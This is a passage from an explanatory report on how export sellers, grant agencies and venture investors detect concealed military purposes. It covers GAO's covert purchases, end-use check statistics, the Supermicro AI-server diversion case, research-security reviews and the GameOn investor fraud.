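| The buyer's claims and its capabilities | A plant says it makes only older types of chip but orders equipment used mainly for advanced ones |
| A new customer and a restricted company | The two share senior managers, or the new customer wants an item that the seller designed for the restricted company |
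| The item and its history | A customer wants servicing for a machine that someone has upgraded since export, or that probably never had the licence it needed |

A few flags involve no comparison, such as reluctance to discuss the end use or evasiveness about whether the product will leave the country. These are probably the easiest for a dishonest buyer to avoid, since the list is public and a buyer can prepare answers. The quantity flag is harder to avoid because the seller knows how many parts an aircraft needs and can find out roughly how many aircraft a country has, whatever the buyer says. The material balance that exposed Iraq's growth media worked in a similar way.

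Declining installation is a particularly useful warning sign. When the price includes installation, a customer who refuses it gives up something of value and prevents an installer from seeing the room where the machine will go. A customer may have an innocent reason to refuse, such as having in-house engineers, but the seller can check that.

The FATF's 2025 report on sanctions evasion groups the methods it found into four types: using intermediaries, hiding beneficial owners to get access to banks, using cryptocurrency and other new technology, and exploiting shipping. Sellers can encounter all four. An intermediary lets the buyer order under a name that raises no concerns, and hiding the owner lets that name pass further checks. Cryptocurrency can hide a payment from banks, and false shipping details conceal where the goods went.

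The FATF also found that only 16% of assessed countries had shown high or substantial effectiveness in applying financial sanctions against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. That figure measures how well countries find and freeze money, not how well they license exports, so a country with a poor rating could still have good licensing officers. For a seller, it is mainly a reason not to assume that a foreign bank has already vetted the buyer.

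### Twelve covert purchases

The spark gap was one of twelve items that GAO's undercover investigators tried to get from American sellers between 2008 and 2009, using the same bogus company and fictitious names. They bought ten of the items and borrowed one. They didn't buy the twelfth, an oscilloscope, because it cost more than $7,500, but the distributor confirmed that it would have sold them one without any verification. Kutz describes what each seller asked for.

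| Item | Result | What the seller asked for or checked |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered spark gap | Bought for $735 | Name and end use on a form |
| Oscilloscope | Available, not bought | Nothing to verify the buyer |
| Accelerometer | Bought for $2,766 | Signed end-user certificate |
| Ten data-line receivers | Bought for $248 | No description of use |
| Inclinometer, which measures tilt | Bought for $548 | No end-user agreement |
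| Gyro chip, used to steer aircraft and missiles | Bought for $3,146 | End-user agreement |
| Two radar and satellite amplifiers | Bought for $227 | End-user agreement |
| Infrared flags that identify friendly troops | Bought for $78 | Military ID required by its own policy, but not requested |
| Body-armour vest | Bought for $2,417 | Military ID, and a call to the card company |
| Night-vision monocular | Bought for $3,600 | Dealer agreement |
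| Two encrypted radios | Borrowed free of charge | Copy of a driving licence |
| F-16 engine computer | Bought for $570 | Driving licence, end-user agreement and a public-records search |

The sellers had no duty to verify any of this because US controls applied to exports, not domestic sales. A seller could still be liable if it knew or had reason to know that the buyer meant to export the item or represented a foreign government. Most of the orders showed no sign of either. The inclinometer's manufacturer told GAO that it had noticed none of the official red flags, and GAO agreed.

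The sellers who did run checks learned little about the buyer. The vest's distributor noticed that the billing and shipping addresses differed, so it called the card company, which could confirm only that the card was valid. This was a sensible check for fraud, but it did not address who wanted the vest. The seller of the engine computer searched public records for a person who did not exist and saw nothing suspicious. A seller who looks only for negative information, and not for evidence that the customer is real, is bound to be reassured.

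The night-vision distributor sold only to soldiers and police, but it signed up the bogus company as a dealer. That gave the investigators access to far more devices than they could have justified as users. The radio distributor lent its equipment to a prospective dealer and offered an investigator a job selling it. Both firms had rules about end users but relaxed them for someone who promised more business.

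GAO mailed dummy versions of the gyro chip and the accelerometer to a country known as a transit point for illegal procurement. Officials were not surprised that the parcels got through, and said they could not search every parcel leaving the United States. One manufacturer stopped its distributor from selling infrared flags, and the distributor of the line receivers said it would consider voluntary controls on online sales.

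### Visits after the sale

Export offices rely mainly on end-use checks to find out whether goods reached the place named on the form. In the US system, an analyst in Washington picks a shipment, and an export control officer posted abroad visits the buyer. The officer tries to account for the goods and see how the buyer is using them, then recommends one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the buyer is complying with the licence and the rules. "Unfavourable" means there are signs of diversion or another violation. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the buyer refused access or nobody could find the business.

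BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, and all but 54 took place after shipment. Its annual report gives no breakdown of the results. The most recent detailed figures are in the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covers checks related mainly to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023.

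| Fiscal year | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 502 |
| Both | 544 (80%) | 38 (6%) | 94 (14%) | 676 |

The unverified cases deserve as much attention as the unfavourable ones. A front company with an empty office would probably be rated unverified, but so would an honest firm that had moved or whose government kept the inspectors out.

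The State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which checks exports of military goods, finds problems much more often. Just under a third of its closed cases were unfavourable in fiscal year 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, compared with just over a third the year before, according to the firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*. The two programmes cover different goods and choose their own cases, so the gap does not show that military buyers are five times as dishonest.

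Neither figure estimates how much of all trade is diverted, because officials choose shipments that look suspicious. The audit found that BIS analysts also chose shipments inconsistently, with one searching the past year's shipments and another going back five years. Most of the analysts interviewed did not know or use the official targeting guidelines, and none had done a formal risk assessment. They searched millions of shipping records, largely with manual searches and spreadsheets.

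Officers physically verify less than 1% of the items exported each year to China and Hong Kong, according to a second audit by the Office of Inspector General (2026). BIS grew from 403 funded positions in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024, but GAO found that it had no long-term plan for how many staff it needs.

An unfavourable check does not always have consequences. Analysts are supposed to put the parties on a watch list, open an investigative lead, and nominate unverified parties for a public list that warns other sellers, but the inspector general found that they did not always do so. BIS had opened 290 cases about exports to Russia or Belarus and closed only seven, because an investigation generally takes four or five years, during which a buyer could place many more orders.

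Convictions are also a poor measure of how many cover stories officials expose. BIS investigations led to 65 convictions in fiscal year 2025, but these included those of people who smuggled guns to Mexico and a man who filed false papers for a stolen-car operation.

### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment about a buyer that allegedly prepared for visits as well as paperwork. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* identifies the defendants as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded an American server manufacturer and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who managed its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The department did not name the manufacturer, but BIS's annual report identifies it as Super Micro.

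Prosecutors allege that the defendants had a company in Southeast Asia order servers containing advanced AI chips as if for its own use, with false records and messages to support that account. They say a logistics firm then repackaged the servers and sent them to China without the required licence. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors link at least $510 million worth to specific diversions between late April and mid-May 2025, though news reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the amount diverted.

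Super Micro's compliance staff audited the buyer. For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with non-working replicas of the servers, of which they had made thousands. Prosecutors say that surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker later preparing some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. The department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say whether it succeeded.

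If the allegations are true, anyone who counted the boxes and compared them with the invoice would have found what they expected. Seeing the servers run would have been a better test. The warehouse was also a clue, because a company that spends $2.5 billion on AI servers would normally want to start using them quickly. A buyer may have to store equipment while it finishes a building, but then an auditor can ask to see the building and its electricity contract.

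Two of the three defendants worked for the seller. Red-flag lists are written for sales staff who want to know the truth about the customer, and they are of little use if senior people at the seller are helping the customer hide it.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice (China Economic Review, 2026, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, summarising a Reuters report). Sun's plea does not settle whether the others are guilty. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The trial has moved from November to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

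### When the customer rents the chips

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting time on it in a data centre abroad and sending its work over the internet. An inspector there would find every server in place and running, but would not know who was using them.

For years, US export controls largely did not cover remote access to computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing such access was not an export. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that exemption considerably. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre if the exporter knows that it will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies whose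 headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing capacity, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that pool resources over a network count together, so an operator has to add up a customer group's use across linked sites.

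The rule makes data-centre operators responsible for much of the checking that sellers of goods already do. Operators and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the countries concerned. Operators must also keep checking after the chips are installed, because a licence requirement can still arise. If a data centre first serves local firms and later rents a large share of its capacity to a Chinese-owned company, the operator needs a licence for the change, even if it had no part in the original export.

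Headquarters are easier to verify than purposes, which is probably an advantage of the rule. An operator can look up a parent company but may know little about what a customer's program is for. Still, a front company with a hidden owner could defeat this check just as it defeats name screening. Purpose does matter for one exemption, which BIS gives to commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products. An operator relying on that exemption needs some way to tell whether a customer is really running one.

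BIS also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. For other buyers in those countries, officials will see the stated end use before the chips leave. Data centres already providing significant computing power to the restricted group have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the rule's effective date, to obtain a licence to continue.

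## How do grant agencies and research-security offices look for concealed military work?

A grant agency looking for concealed military work needs to know whether the applicant has undisclosed ties, such as a post at a foreign military university, and whether the work itself could serve a weapons purpose. Ties are easier to check, much as a data-centre operator can look up a customer's headquarters more easily than it can find out what the customer's program is for. Most current systems mainly check for ties.

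A project can raise one of these concerns without the other. A check on foreign ties would flag a physicist who hides a second salary from a Chinese university but only studies distant galaxies. It would pass a physicist who has no foreign ties but is building a navigation sensor that would also suit a missile.

### What applicants must disclose

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US agency that funds research across all the sciences, helped write common disclosure forms for the federal government after a January 2021 presidential memorandum. As NSF's chief of research security, Keiser (2026) described the forms and the checks behind them to Congress in *Protecting American Innovation*.

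The senior people on a proposal list their appointments and all other money and resources that support their research. NSF's *Important Notice No. 149* (2025) also requires applicants to keep copies of the contracts behind any foreign post or foreign funding and provide them on request. A contract can be much more informative than an entry on a form, since someone may accurately list a "visiting professorship" when the contract also obliges them to set up a laboratory abroad.

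Senior researchers must also certify that they do not belong to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program". In such a program, a foreign government or institution rewards a researcher for acts such as passing on unpublished American work without permission or hiding the arrangement from an employer. Lead scientists repeat the certification every year.

Universities must separately tell NSF each year about financial support of $50,000 or more that they themselves receive from any source associated with China, North Korea, Russia or Iran, including support that arrives through an intermediary. But NSF attributes a company's money to the country where the company is incorporated. If a Chinese defence group gave money through a firm registered elsewhere, the university might not report it unless the university learned that the firm was an agent or intermediary.

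### One proposal from submission to decision

Suppose a university team applies for a grant to build a quantum sensor that maps groundwater. The lead scientist discloses one job, two other grants and a collaboration with an institute abroad.

A university's research-security office may see a proposal before the grant agency does. Stony Brook University's *National Science Foundation (NSF) Research Security Guidance* describes an office that screens foreign partners against US restricted-party lists and reviews foreign appointments and export-control questions. The office asks scientists to contact it before they submit a proposal, and again before they accept a new foreign post or partner. Such an office can learn things the agency would struggle to find out, such as who actually works in the laboratory. But it depends largely on scientists to come forward, and it is part of a university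 that stands to benefit from the grant.

At the agency, other scientists judge the proposal's merit before the security review. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, likewise does its security review after selecting proposals for a possible award. This order saves a lot of work because most proposals fail on merit, but it also means that the agency already wants to fund the science by the time anyone looks for a concealed purpose.

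Security staff then compare the disclosures with what they can find elsewhere. The Department of War (2026) mentions publications, CVs, announcements on institutions' websites and social media posts as places where undisclosed ties may appear. In the groundwater case, the author line of an old paper might list a second employer for the lead scientist, or the acknowledgements might name a foreign funder. A patent might name a co-inventor from a defence institute. These records are better evidence than anything in the application because scientists write them for other readers, often years before they apply for a grant, and cannot easily withdraw them.

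A mismatch may still be innocent, since two scientists may share a name or a journal may have printed an honorary title that lapsed long ago. NSF's *Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST)* (2024), a memo setting out the agency's review process, therefore directs staff to flag possible problems and then decide whether to ask the university for more information.

The foreign institute needs to be checked separately. Staff can first see whether it is on a restricted-party list. If it isn't, they can look for signs that it exists outside the scientist's own papers, such as other authors, students and a street address. This would have helped with the Chinese military scientists in Joske's study who claimed to come from nonexistent academic institutions. If the institute is real, its local-language website is often more useful than the English version, which may omit military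 projects it advertises at home. Public tender announcements can show who pays it.

If a concern remains, the agency can still fund the project with conditions. Keiser gave two examples, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The team might give up funding from a worrying source, or report to NSF more often so that staff would notice the research moving into a sensitive area. Frequent reports are a weaker safeguard against deliberate deception because the team writes them.

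### The Defense Department's risk matrix

A risk matrix is a table showing reviewers which facts about an applicant should lead to refusal, which call for conditions and which need no action. The Defense Department issued its first department-wide matrix in June 2023 and has updated it every year, according to the University of Illinois' *Department of Defense (DoW) Updated Risk Matrix*. The 2026 version, which has four factors, came out in March and had to take effect by 8 May.

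| Factor | Grounds for refusal | Grounds for conditions, if within the past five years |
|---|---|---|
| Talent programmes | The researcher takes part in a malign programme now | Signs that the researcher took part, or a co-author who does |
| Funding | None | Money from a country or organisation of concern |
| Patents | None | A US-funded invention patented first in a country of concern, an undisclosed patent filed first in another foreign country, or a patent with someone from a listed organisation |
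| Listed organisations | Joint research with a listed organisation or its employees, or funding for either | An affiliation with a listed organisation, or a co-author who has one |

Reviewers may not reject a proposal for co-authorship alone. A pattern of significant omissions counts against the applicant, so leaving several foreign posts off a form may hurt an application more than the posts themselves would. The department also bars grants for research that would use equipment from a listed organisation.

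All four factors in the matrix concern ties, and none covers what the research is for. The Defense Department openly funds research because it may be militarily useful, so it can hardly treat military usefulness as a warning sign. It wants to keep the results from another country's armed forces. The matrix therefore doesn't help a civilian agency that adopts it to spot a weapons project presented as civilian science.

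The matrix also applies only to people the university names as essential to the project, such as the lead scientist, and its definition of an affiliation leaves out undergraduate and graduate students. About half of the scientists Joske counted went abroad on short visits. A university would be unlikely to name such a visitor as essential, although the visitor might see all the results.

### Lists of institutions

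The Defense Department checks names against 13 lists. One, the "1286 list", is specifically for research and includes foreign academic institutions. Another names companies that the department considers part of the Chinese military, and others come from the sanctions and export-control authorities. Two concern telecommunications, and one is used to enforce a law against forced labour in Xinjiang. A reviewer who finds a match should check which list it came from, because the match could be a telecoms supplier or a missile institute.

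Like the lists that sellers use, these lists miss institutions that are new or use another name. Universities can also check an applicant's publications, which most buyers don't have. If a supposedly civilian institute repeatedly publishes papers with co-authors from a military university, those papers may reveal its military ties long before officials add it to a list.

Departments can also learn from each other's reviews. In January 2026 the Defense Department ordered a shared repository of risk reviews, according to its announcement. Without one, a scientist whose explanation failed to satisfy the Navy might give the Air Force the same one, and the Air Force's reviewers would have to assess it without the Navy's findings.

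### From conditions to a ban

NSF has so far dealt with listed organisations case by case, but its *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, a letter to researchers dated 8 July 2026, announces a stricter policy. Senior researchers will not be allowed to work with a listed organisation on an NSF project, and during the award they may not hold a post there or accept its research money. Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, described the change as a move to a full ban. Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists* puts the number of lists at 12.

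NSF plans to introduce the ban, together with new grant rules, in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. Public comments on the draft rules closed on 24 August. Neely (2026) wrote in *FASEB Urges NSF to Revise Draft Financial Assistance Guidance* that a federation of American biology societies supported the aim of stronger research security but thought several provisions could work against the draft's goals. A Senate bill, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, would extend a similar ban to all federally funded research.

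A ban makes decisions about known organisations quicker and more consistent, but its effect on hidden ties is less clear. A scientist who disclosed a tie under the case-by-case system could often expect to negotiate conditions and keep the grant. Because a ban would make that scientist give up either the tie or the money, it gives a dishonest scientist more reason not to disclose. NSF will also require senior researchers and universities to certify compliance when they apply, which makes a false answer easier to punish later but does not reveal a hidden tie.

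Canada combines a list of institutions with a list of technologies. Its Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern, announced in January 2024, covers grant proposals that aim to advance a listed sensitive technology. The federal granting agencies refuse these proposals if any researcher on them is currently affiliated with, or supported by, a named institution with military or state-security connections. The astronomer with a second salary would probably pass because studying distant galaxies does not advance a listed technology, and so would the sensor-builder with no foreign ties.

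| | NSF | US Defense Department | Canada (2024 policy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which proposals get a security review | Quantum research and many technology programmes | Fundamental research selected for a possible award | Proposals that aim to advance a listed technology |
| Joint work with a listed organisation | Case by case, with a ban planned | Refused, with rare waivers | Refused if a researcher has a current affiliation |
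| Past affiliations | Review focuses on active appointments | Conditions if within five years | Not a bar in themselves |
| Possible weapons uses | A review team considers them | Not in the matrix | Only through the list of technologies |

The five-year look-back in the Defense Department's matrix lets reviewers spot a tie that ended shortly before the application and ask whether it really ended.

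### Asking what the work could be used for

NSF is the only one of the three with a step that directly addresses weapons uses. Congress required it to consider national security, so it added a third part to TRUST, alongside the checks on ties and disclosure. A team of five or six people reads the results of those checks and discusses what national security concerns the project could foreseeably raise. The team includes programme staff, security staff and NSF subject experts. Specialists from other parts of government may attend as observers.

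NSF hesitated to admit the observers. AIP reported that Keiser spoke of "real concern" about letting anyone from outside the agency into proposal review. The concern is understandable, since applicants share unpublished ideas on the assumption that few people will read them. But an expert in groundwater may not recognise a component of a guidance system, and most of the people who would recognise it work for the armed forces or the intelligence services.

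If the team finds a serious concern, NSF discusses it with the university. Keiser said NSF would not necessarily end the research and might instead ask defence officials whether the project belonged with them. That response suits an honest applicant who has overlooked a military application, and it would at least require an applicant with a concealed purpose to explain the project to people who know the military field.

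Almost any good result in quantum sensing, part of the field NSF chose for its pilot, could have a military use, so asking whether a project *could* serve a weapons purpose will seldom separate a cover story from ordinary science. Reviewers can learn more by asking whether the civilian purpose explains the whole design. A groundwater sensor can sit still in a field while it takes a reading. If the budget pays for one that works on a fast-moving vehicle, the reviewer can ask who needs that capability. A similar comparison, of quantity rather than performance, exposed Iraq's growth media. This check requires a technical reader and some time, but no intelligence reporting.

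Biology has a separate kind of review that examines the experiment itself. Under a US policy on dual-use research published in May 2024, scientists assess whether their work with certain microbes or toxins could produce results that others might misuse to cause serious harm, and their institution and funder review the assessment. In May 2025 an executive order called for the policy to be revised or replaced. This kind of review can catch risky work by someone with no suspicious ties, but it relies on the scientist's own account of the experiment. It was designed for honest researchers who may not have noticed a danger, and a dishonest one can mislead reviewers by describing a different experiment.

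The regulation that set up Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme for 2021 to 2027, requires projects to have an "exclusive focus on civil applications". Technology that also has military uses can still qualify, provided that the project itself pursues civilian aims. Reviewers must judge those aims from the applicant's own proposal, and a partner that plans to put the results to military use can agree to entirely civilian objectives and meet them all.

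In 2025 the European Commission proposed opening more of the EU's research funding to dual-use projects. This would remove one motive for a cover story, because a company that hoped to sell to European armies could say so and still apply. Applicants secretly working for a foreign weapons programme would have as much reason to hide it as before.

### When a university is the cover

A university address reassures suppliers and foreign scientists, because suppliers expect laboratories to buy unusual equipment in small quantities and scientists expect other scientists to ask technical questions. Iraq used these expectations at Al Fudaliyah, where an agricultural and water research centre made a toxin for weapons.

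Other cases involve genuine research at real universities. *Trends in Technology Acquisition*, guidance by the nonproliferation research centre CNS, describes a quantum communications network that an Austrian and a Chinese university developed together, using several American components. The network could protect bank data or carry military messages, so China gained a technology with military uses without anyone needing to lie about the project.

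CNS also found joint papers and patents linking American and European researchers to Russian scientists suspected of working on hypersonic weapons. The joint work, mostly from before 2014, covered combustion, fuel injection and other problems of very fast flight. Each topic has civilian uses, so a foreign co-author who looked only at the paper in hand would have had little reason for doubt. Someone who listed all the Russian institute's publications might have noticed that the topics together covered many of the problems of one kind of vehicle. A research-security office can compile such a list from public databases, but a single scientist rarely would.

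Some researchers worked on similar projects under American and Chinese government grants at the same time. CNS describes an aerospace case at Texas A&M University and a medical case at Ohio State University. The medical case shows that a hidden grant does not necessarily mean a hidden weapons purpose. A check for overlapping funding can find both researchers, but someone still has to review the research to see whether either project has military value.

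CNS says that illicit acquisition methods are generally less sophisticated than people assume and often show poor tradecraft. That is encouraging for university offices with no intelligence staff, although careless schemes are also the most likely to be found. CNS also notes that many countries lack adequate controls on sensitive technology in universities, so an office abroad may have vouched for a colleague without checking.

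As well as grants, NSF gives university researchers time on powerful computers through a programme called ACCESS. It tightened the programme's safeguards in 2026 after discussions with a House committee. A scientist who wants computing time for a concealed project submits a research plan much like any other, and the work leaves no equipment to inspect.

### Small companies with research grants

US government agencies also fund research by small companies through the Small Business Innovation Research programme and a sister programme for companies that work with research institutions. NSF uses the same analytical tools on these applicants as on some university proposals.

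A newer law requires agencies to assess specific security risks for every proposal in the two programmes, according to Craft, a company that sells due-diligence software. Under the Defense Department's previous rule, Craft says, officials had to refuse a proposal only if they found both a risk factor and a resulting harm. Craft advises agencies and companies to keep the security assessment under the newer law separate from the ordinary financial and legal checks.

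Agencies need to screen small companies differently from universities because a two-year-old company, unlike a professor, may have published nothing. Its owners, lenders and customers are then the best guide to whom it serves, but much of that information is private, so the agency has to ask for it.

### An hour per award

NSF receives more than 43,000 proposals a year and makes about 8,300 awards, according to R&D World's *NSF mandates immediate open access while disallowing grant funds*. Legis1 reported that Keiser told Congress the research-security office had five staff, down from ten in 2024. If five people each worked 1,800 hours a year and did nothing else, they would have about 65 minutes for each award, or under 13 minutes for each proposal. NSF estimates that an applicant spends 120 hours on a proposal.

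NSF started the TRUST pilot in fiscal year 2025 with quantum research and extended it in 2026 to many programmes in its technology directorate. It expects to add more critical research programmes from late fiscal year 2027, "as resources permit". NSF's research-security office has less review work because TRUST does not yet cover every programme and staff from other parts of NSF sit on the review teams. But the office also writes policy, runs training and works with other agencies.

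In December 2025, officials from several agencies told Congress that cuts had not hindered their work on research-security requirements, according to *Agencies Report on Research Security Progress* (McKenzie, 2025). Most of these requirements fall on researchers, who fill in the forms and take the training, and on universities, which collect the certificates and report foreign money. An agency can therefore introduce the requirements on schedule and still have few people to check whether the answers are true, with very little time for each file.

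Software may help with these checks. Keiser points out that agencies can search the disclosure forms they hold from very large numbers of researchers together, looking for undisclosed affiliations or overlapping grants. NSF has also paid for a due-diligence tool called ARGUS, which its developers planned to release in July 2026. Such tools can search thousands of publications for a second employer much faster than a person can. They cannot find a tie that never appeared in print, and a person must still decide whether each match is the right researcher and whether it matters.

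NSF has taken few enforcement actions relative to the number of awards it makes. It has suspended 72 awards and terminated 20 on referrals from its inspector general. It has also imposed 16 government-wide debarments or voluntary exclusions and 17 government-wide suspensions, and says it recovered or protected more than $20 million. Keiser did not give the period these figures cover or say how many cases involved military work. Many could be cases of undisclosed salary from a civilian university.

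The Defense Department has collected more detailed numbers. Its *DoD Component Decision Matrix to Inform Fundamental Research Proposal Mitigation Decisions* (2024) directed the department's branches to report twice a year how many security reviews they had done, how many proposals they had rejected as a result, and why. Those reports would show how often a known tie led to a rejection, but not how many hidden ties the reviewers missed. In 2025, NSF made its first awards for outside research on the scale of the problem, according to Keiser (2025) in *Research Security*.

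## How do investors find out what a company is really building?

Venture investors can ask for more information before they invest than grant agencies can before they award a grant, but they mostly want to know whether the business will make money. A company that secretly works for a foreign army may well make money, so it can pass many of the investors' checks without lying.

### One investment from pitch to board seat

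Suppose a fund is considering putting $5 million into a start-up that builds drones for inspecting wind turbines. The start-up has 12 engineers and one large customer, an engineering firm abroad. The fund does not know that this firm buys equipment for an army.

The fund looks into the founders first. It can confirm their degrees and jobs with universities and former employers, and search their papers and patents for undisclosed ties, as grant agencies do. It can also search court records, but this can miss sealed documents. Axios' *AI startup CEO kept doing deals after secret fraud plea* (2026) describes Arya Bolurfrushan, whose AI start-up had raised over $60 million from well-known investors. He pleaded guilty in June 2025 to taking part in an insider-trading scheme, but prosecutors did not unseal the documents until July 2026, so an investor searching public records in between would not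 have found the plea.

The fund next checks the ownership table, which lists the shareholders and their stakes. If a holding company in a third country owns 12% of the start-up, the fund can ask who its beneficial owner is. It should also ask about loans that may later convert into shares and side agreements that give someone a say over who can buy the technology. An army that wants drones rather than profits has little reason to own shares, so its influence is more likely to appear in a loan or a customer contract.

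For the technical review, the fund might hire an engineer to compare the design with its stated purpose. A drone that inspects wind turbines has to hover steadily beside a blade. If half the staff are working on keeping it on course when satellite navigation is jammed, the engineer can ask whether any wind-farm owner asked for that. An honest company may be aiming at several markets, but its business plan should mention them.

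Many technical reviews instead check whether the product works at all. In an essay on exaggerated AI claims, Nisli describes Nate, a shopping app whose founder raised over $42 million by promising automated purchases. US authorities allege that contract workers handled most of the orders, and that engineers secretly processed orders by hand during demonstrations for investors. UT Ventures' *AI Company Due Diligence Framework*, a checklist for investors, recommends a live, unscripted demonstration using inputs that the investor supplies. That is a good way to catch a fake product, but the drone in the example is real and would perform well in such a demonstration.

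The fund then telephones the engineering firm, which confirms that it bought 60 drones and is pleased with them. The fund still needs to know how many turbines the firm inspects, because 60 drones would be far too many for 40 turbines. A useful question from the UT Ventures checklist is what the three biggest customers use the product for every day. The fund could also ask to watch an inspection.

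The start-up also opens its data room, a shared online store of company documents. If it is concealing a military project, the documents might show costs that the civilian business does not explain, such as the lease of a test range or repeated travel to a place with no wind farms. Missing documents can also be informative, because a company that exports sensitive equipment should have records showing how it classified the equipment under export law.

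Investors increasingly use AI tools to summarise data rooms. In Bloomberg Government's *AI's Due Diligence Applications Need Rigorous Human Oversight* (2026), two lawyers warn against relying on these tools without checking their output. An accurate summary can also mislead investors if the contract it summarises is forged.

Before the investment closes, the founders sign promises about the company, called representations and warranties. The fund can ask them to promise that they have disclosed every military customer, owner and project. Like an end-user statement, this promise proves little, but the fund can sue for breach of contract if it is false.

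After the deal closes, the fund may pay in stages, and it may have a board seat and information rights, which are contractual rights to regular accounts and other records. A director can see whether the company ever finds a second turbine customer, or whether one buyer's requests keep changing the product. But most of what a director reads comes from the founders, who may have been preparing misleading reports for years.

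### How references and documents can fail

GameOn, a San Francisco chatbot company, raised more than $60 million between 2020 and 2024. In January 2025 US prosecutors charged its founder, Alexander Beckman, and his wife, Valerie Lau Beckman, a lawyer who worked on its deals, with defrauding investors. The case involves no alleged military purpose and shows only how an investor's checks can fail. The charges are unproven. The Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Alexander Beckman et al, 25-CR-00012 RFL* lists a jury trial for September 2027 in its court calendar, but it also mentions possible guilty pleas.

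GameOn had real customers, including American sports leagues. One league used its chatbot and would presumably have confirmed this to any investor who called. But according to the indictment, the Department of Justice's *USA v. Alexander Beckman and Valerie Lau Beckman* (2025), GameOn paid that league hundreds of thousands of dollars and received nothing back. In June 2023, a partner at an investment firm asked Beckman for a bank statement as proof of revenue from the league. Beckman allegedly sent a fake one, and the firm invested about $3 million the next month. The partner should also have asked the league how much it paid GameOn.

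| What investors looked at | What the document showed | What prosecutors say was true |
|---|---|---|
| A bank balance on 15 May 2021 | About $5.96 million | The account was overdrawn |
| Sales in 2022 | About $68.6 million | Under $1 million |
| A payment from the league | $3.28 million | No such payment |
| A bank balance on 31 May 2024 | About $13.35 million | $25.93 |

Some of the false information appeared to come from other people. Prosecutors allege that Beckman set up email accounts in the names of a consultant, GameOn's part-time finance chief and two bank employees, among others. An investor who replied to one of those addresses would have been writing to Beckman. The Department of Justice's *Founder And Former CEO Of San Francisco Technology Company And Attorney Indicted* (2025) says he also misused the name of a sports league employee.

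Beckman also allegedly forged two audit reports in the names of reputable accounting firms. His wife worked for a venture capital firm, and prosecutors say she gave him genuine audit reports on other companies from its files to use as models. Neither accounting firm had audited GameOn. Investors could have discovered this by calling the firms' public switchboards.

In June 2024 a GameOn director who represented one of the investors decided to get a statement directly from the bank. Beckman said one would be ready to collect that day. Prosecutors allege that his wife had already taken a fake statement to the branch and asked an employee to print it and keep it in an envelope. Beckman and the director picked it up together. The director was right to look outside the company's own files, but Beckman had arranged the visit.

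A founder may also control the customer. In April 2026 prosecutors unsealed an indictment of executives of iLearningEngines, another AI company. According to Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026), the defendants allegedly controlled a purported customer. An investor who called such a customer for a reference would in effect be calling the company. These charges are also unproven. Three weeks before the unsealing, Miller & Chevalier (2026), the law firm defending the former chief executive, announced that a federal court had dismissed a shareholder lawsuit over the company's revenue. The court found that the shareholders had not adequately alleged false statements or intent, so it never tested the revenue figures at trial.

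For the drone start-up, the fund could run the equivalent check by finding a wind-farm owner who was not on the founders' list and asking who inspects the turbines. The owner has no stake in the deal, and the fund can get the phone number without the founders' help.

### Why investors may miss a military purpose

An army that buys through an engineering firm may order in bulk, pay in advance and order again, which looks like strong demand in a pitch. A cautious investor may worry that the start-up depends on one customer, but usually only because that customer might leave. The investor may then ask the start-up to get a longer contract, which the army would willingly accept through the firm.

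Standard questions may not help. The UT Ventures checklist for AI companies has dozens, on subjects including profit margins, cybersecurity, staff turnover and training data, but none about beneficial owners, export controls or military use. This is only one checklist, but a fund could follow it carefully and never ask about any of these.

Investors also often have little time to check what they are told. One GameOn investor received false accounts on 18 and 19 May 2021 and wired about $2.5 million on 21 May. The investor may have been studying GameOn for longer, but had at most three days to check those figures.

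Investors can also be too reassured by each other's involvement, though a long list of investors is weak evidence that any of them called the company's partners. The founder of Kalder, a technology start-up, pleaded guilty to securities fraud after misleading more than a dozen venture investors about its revenue and brand partners, according to the Department of Justice's *Kalder CEO Pleads Guilty To Securities Fraud*.

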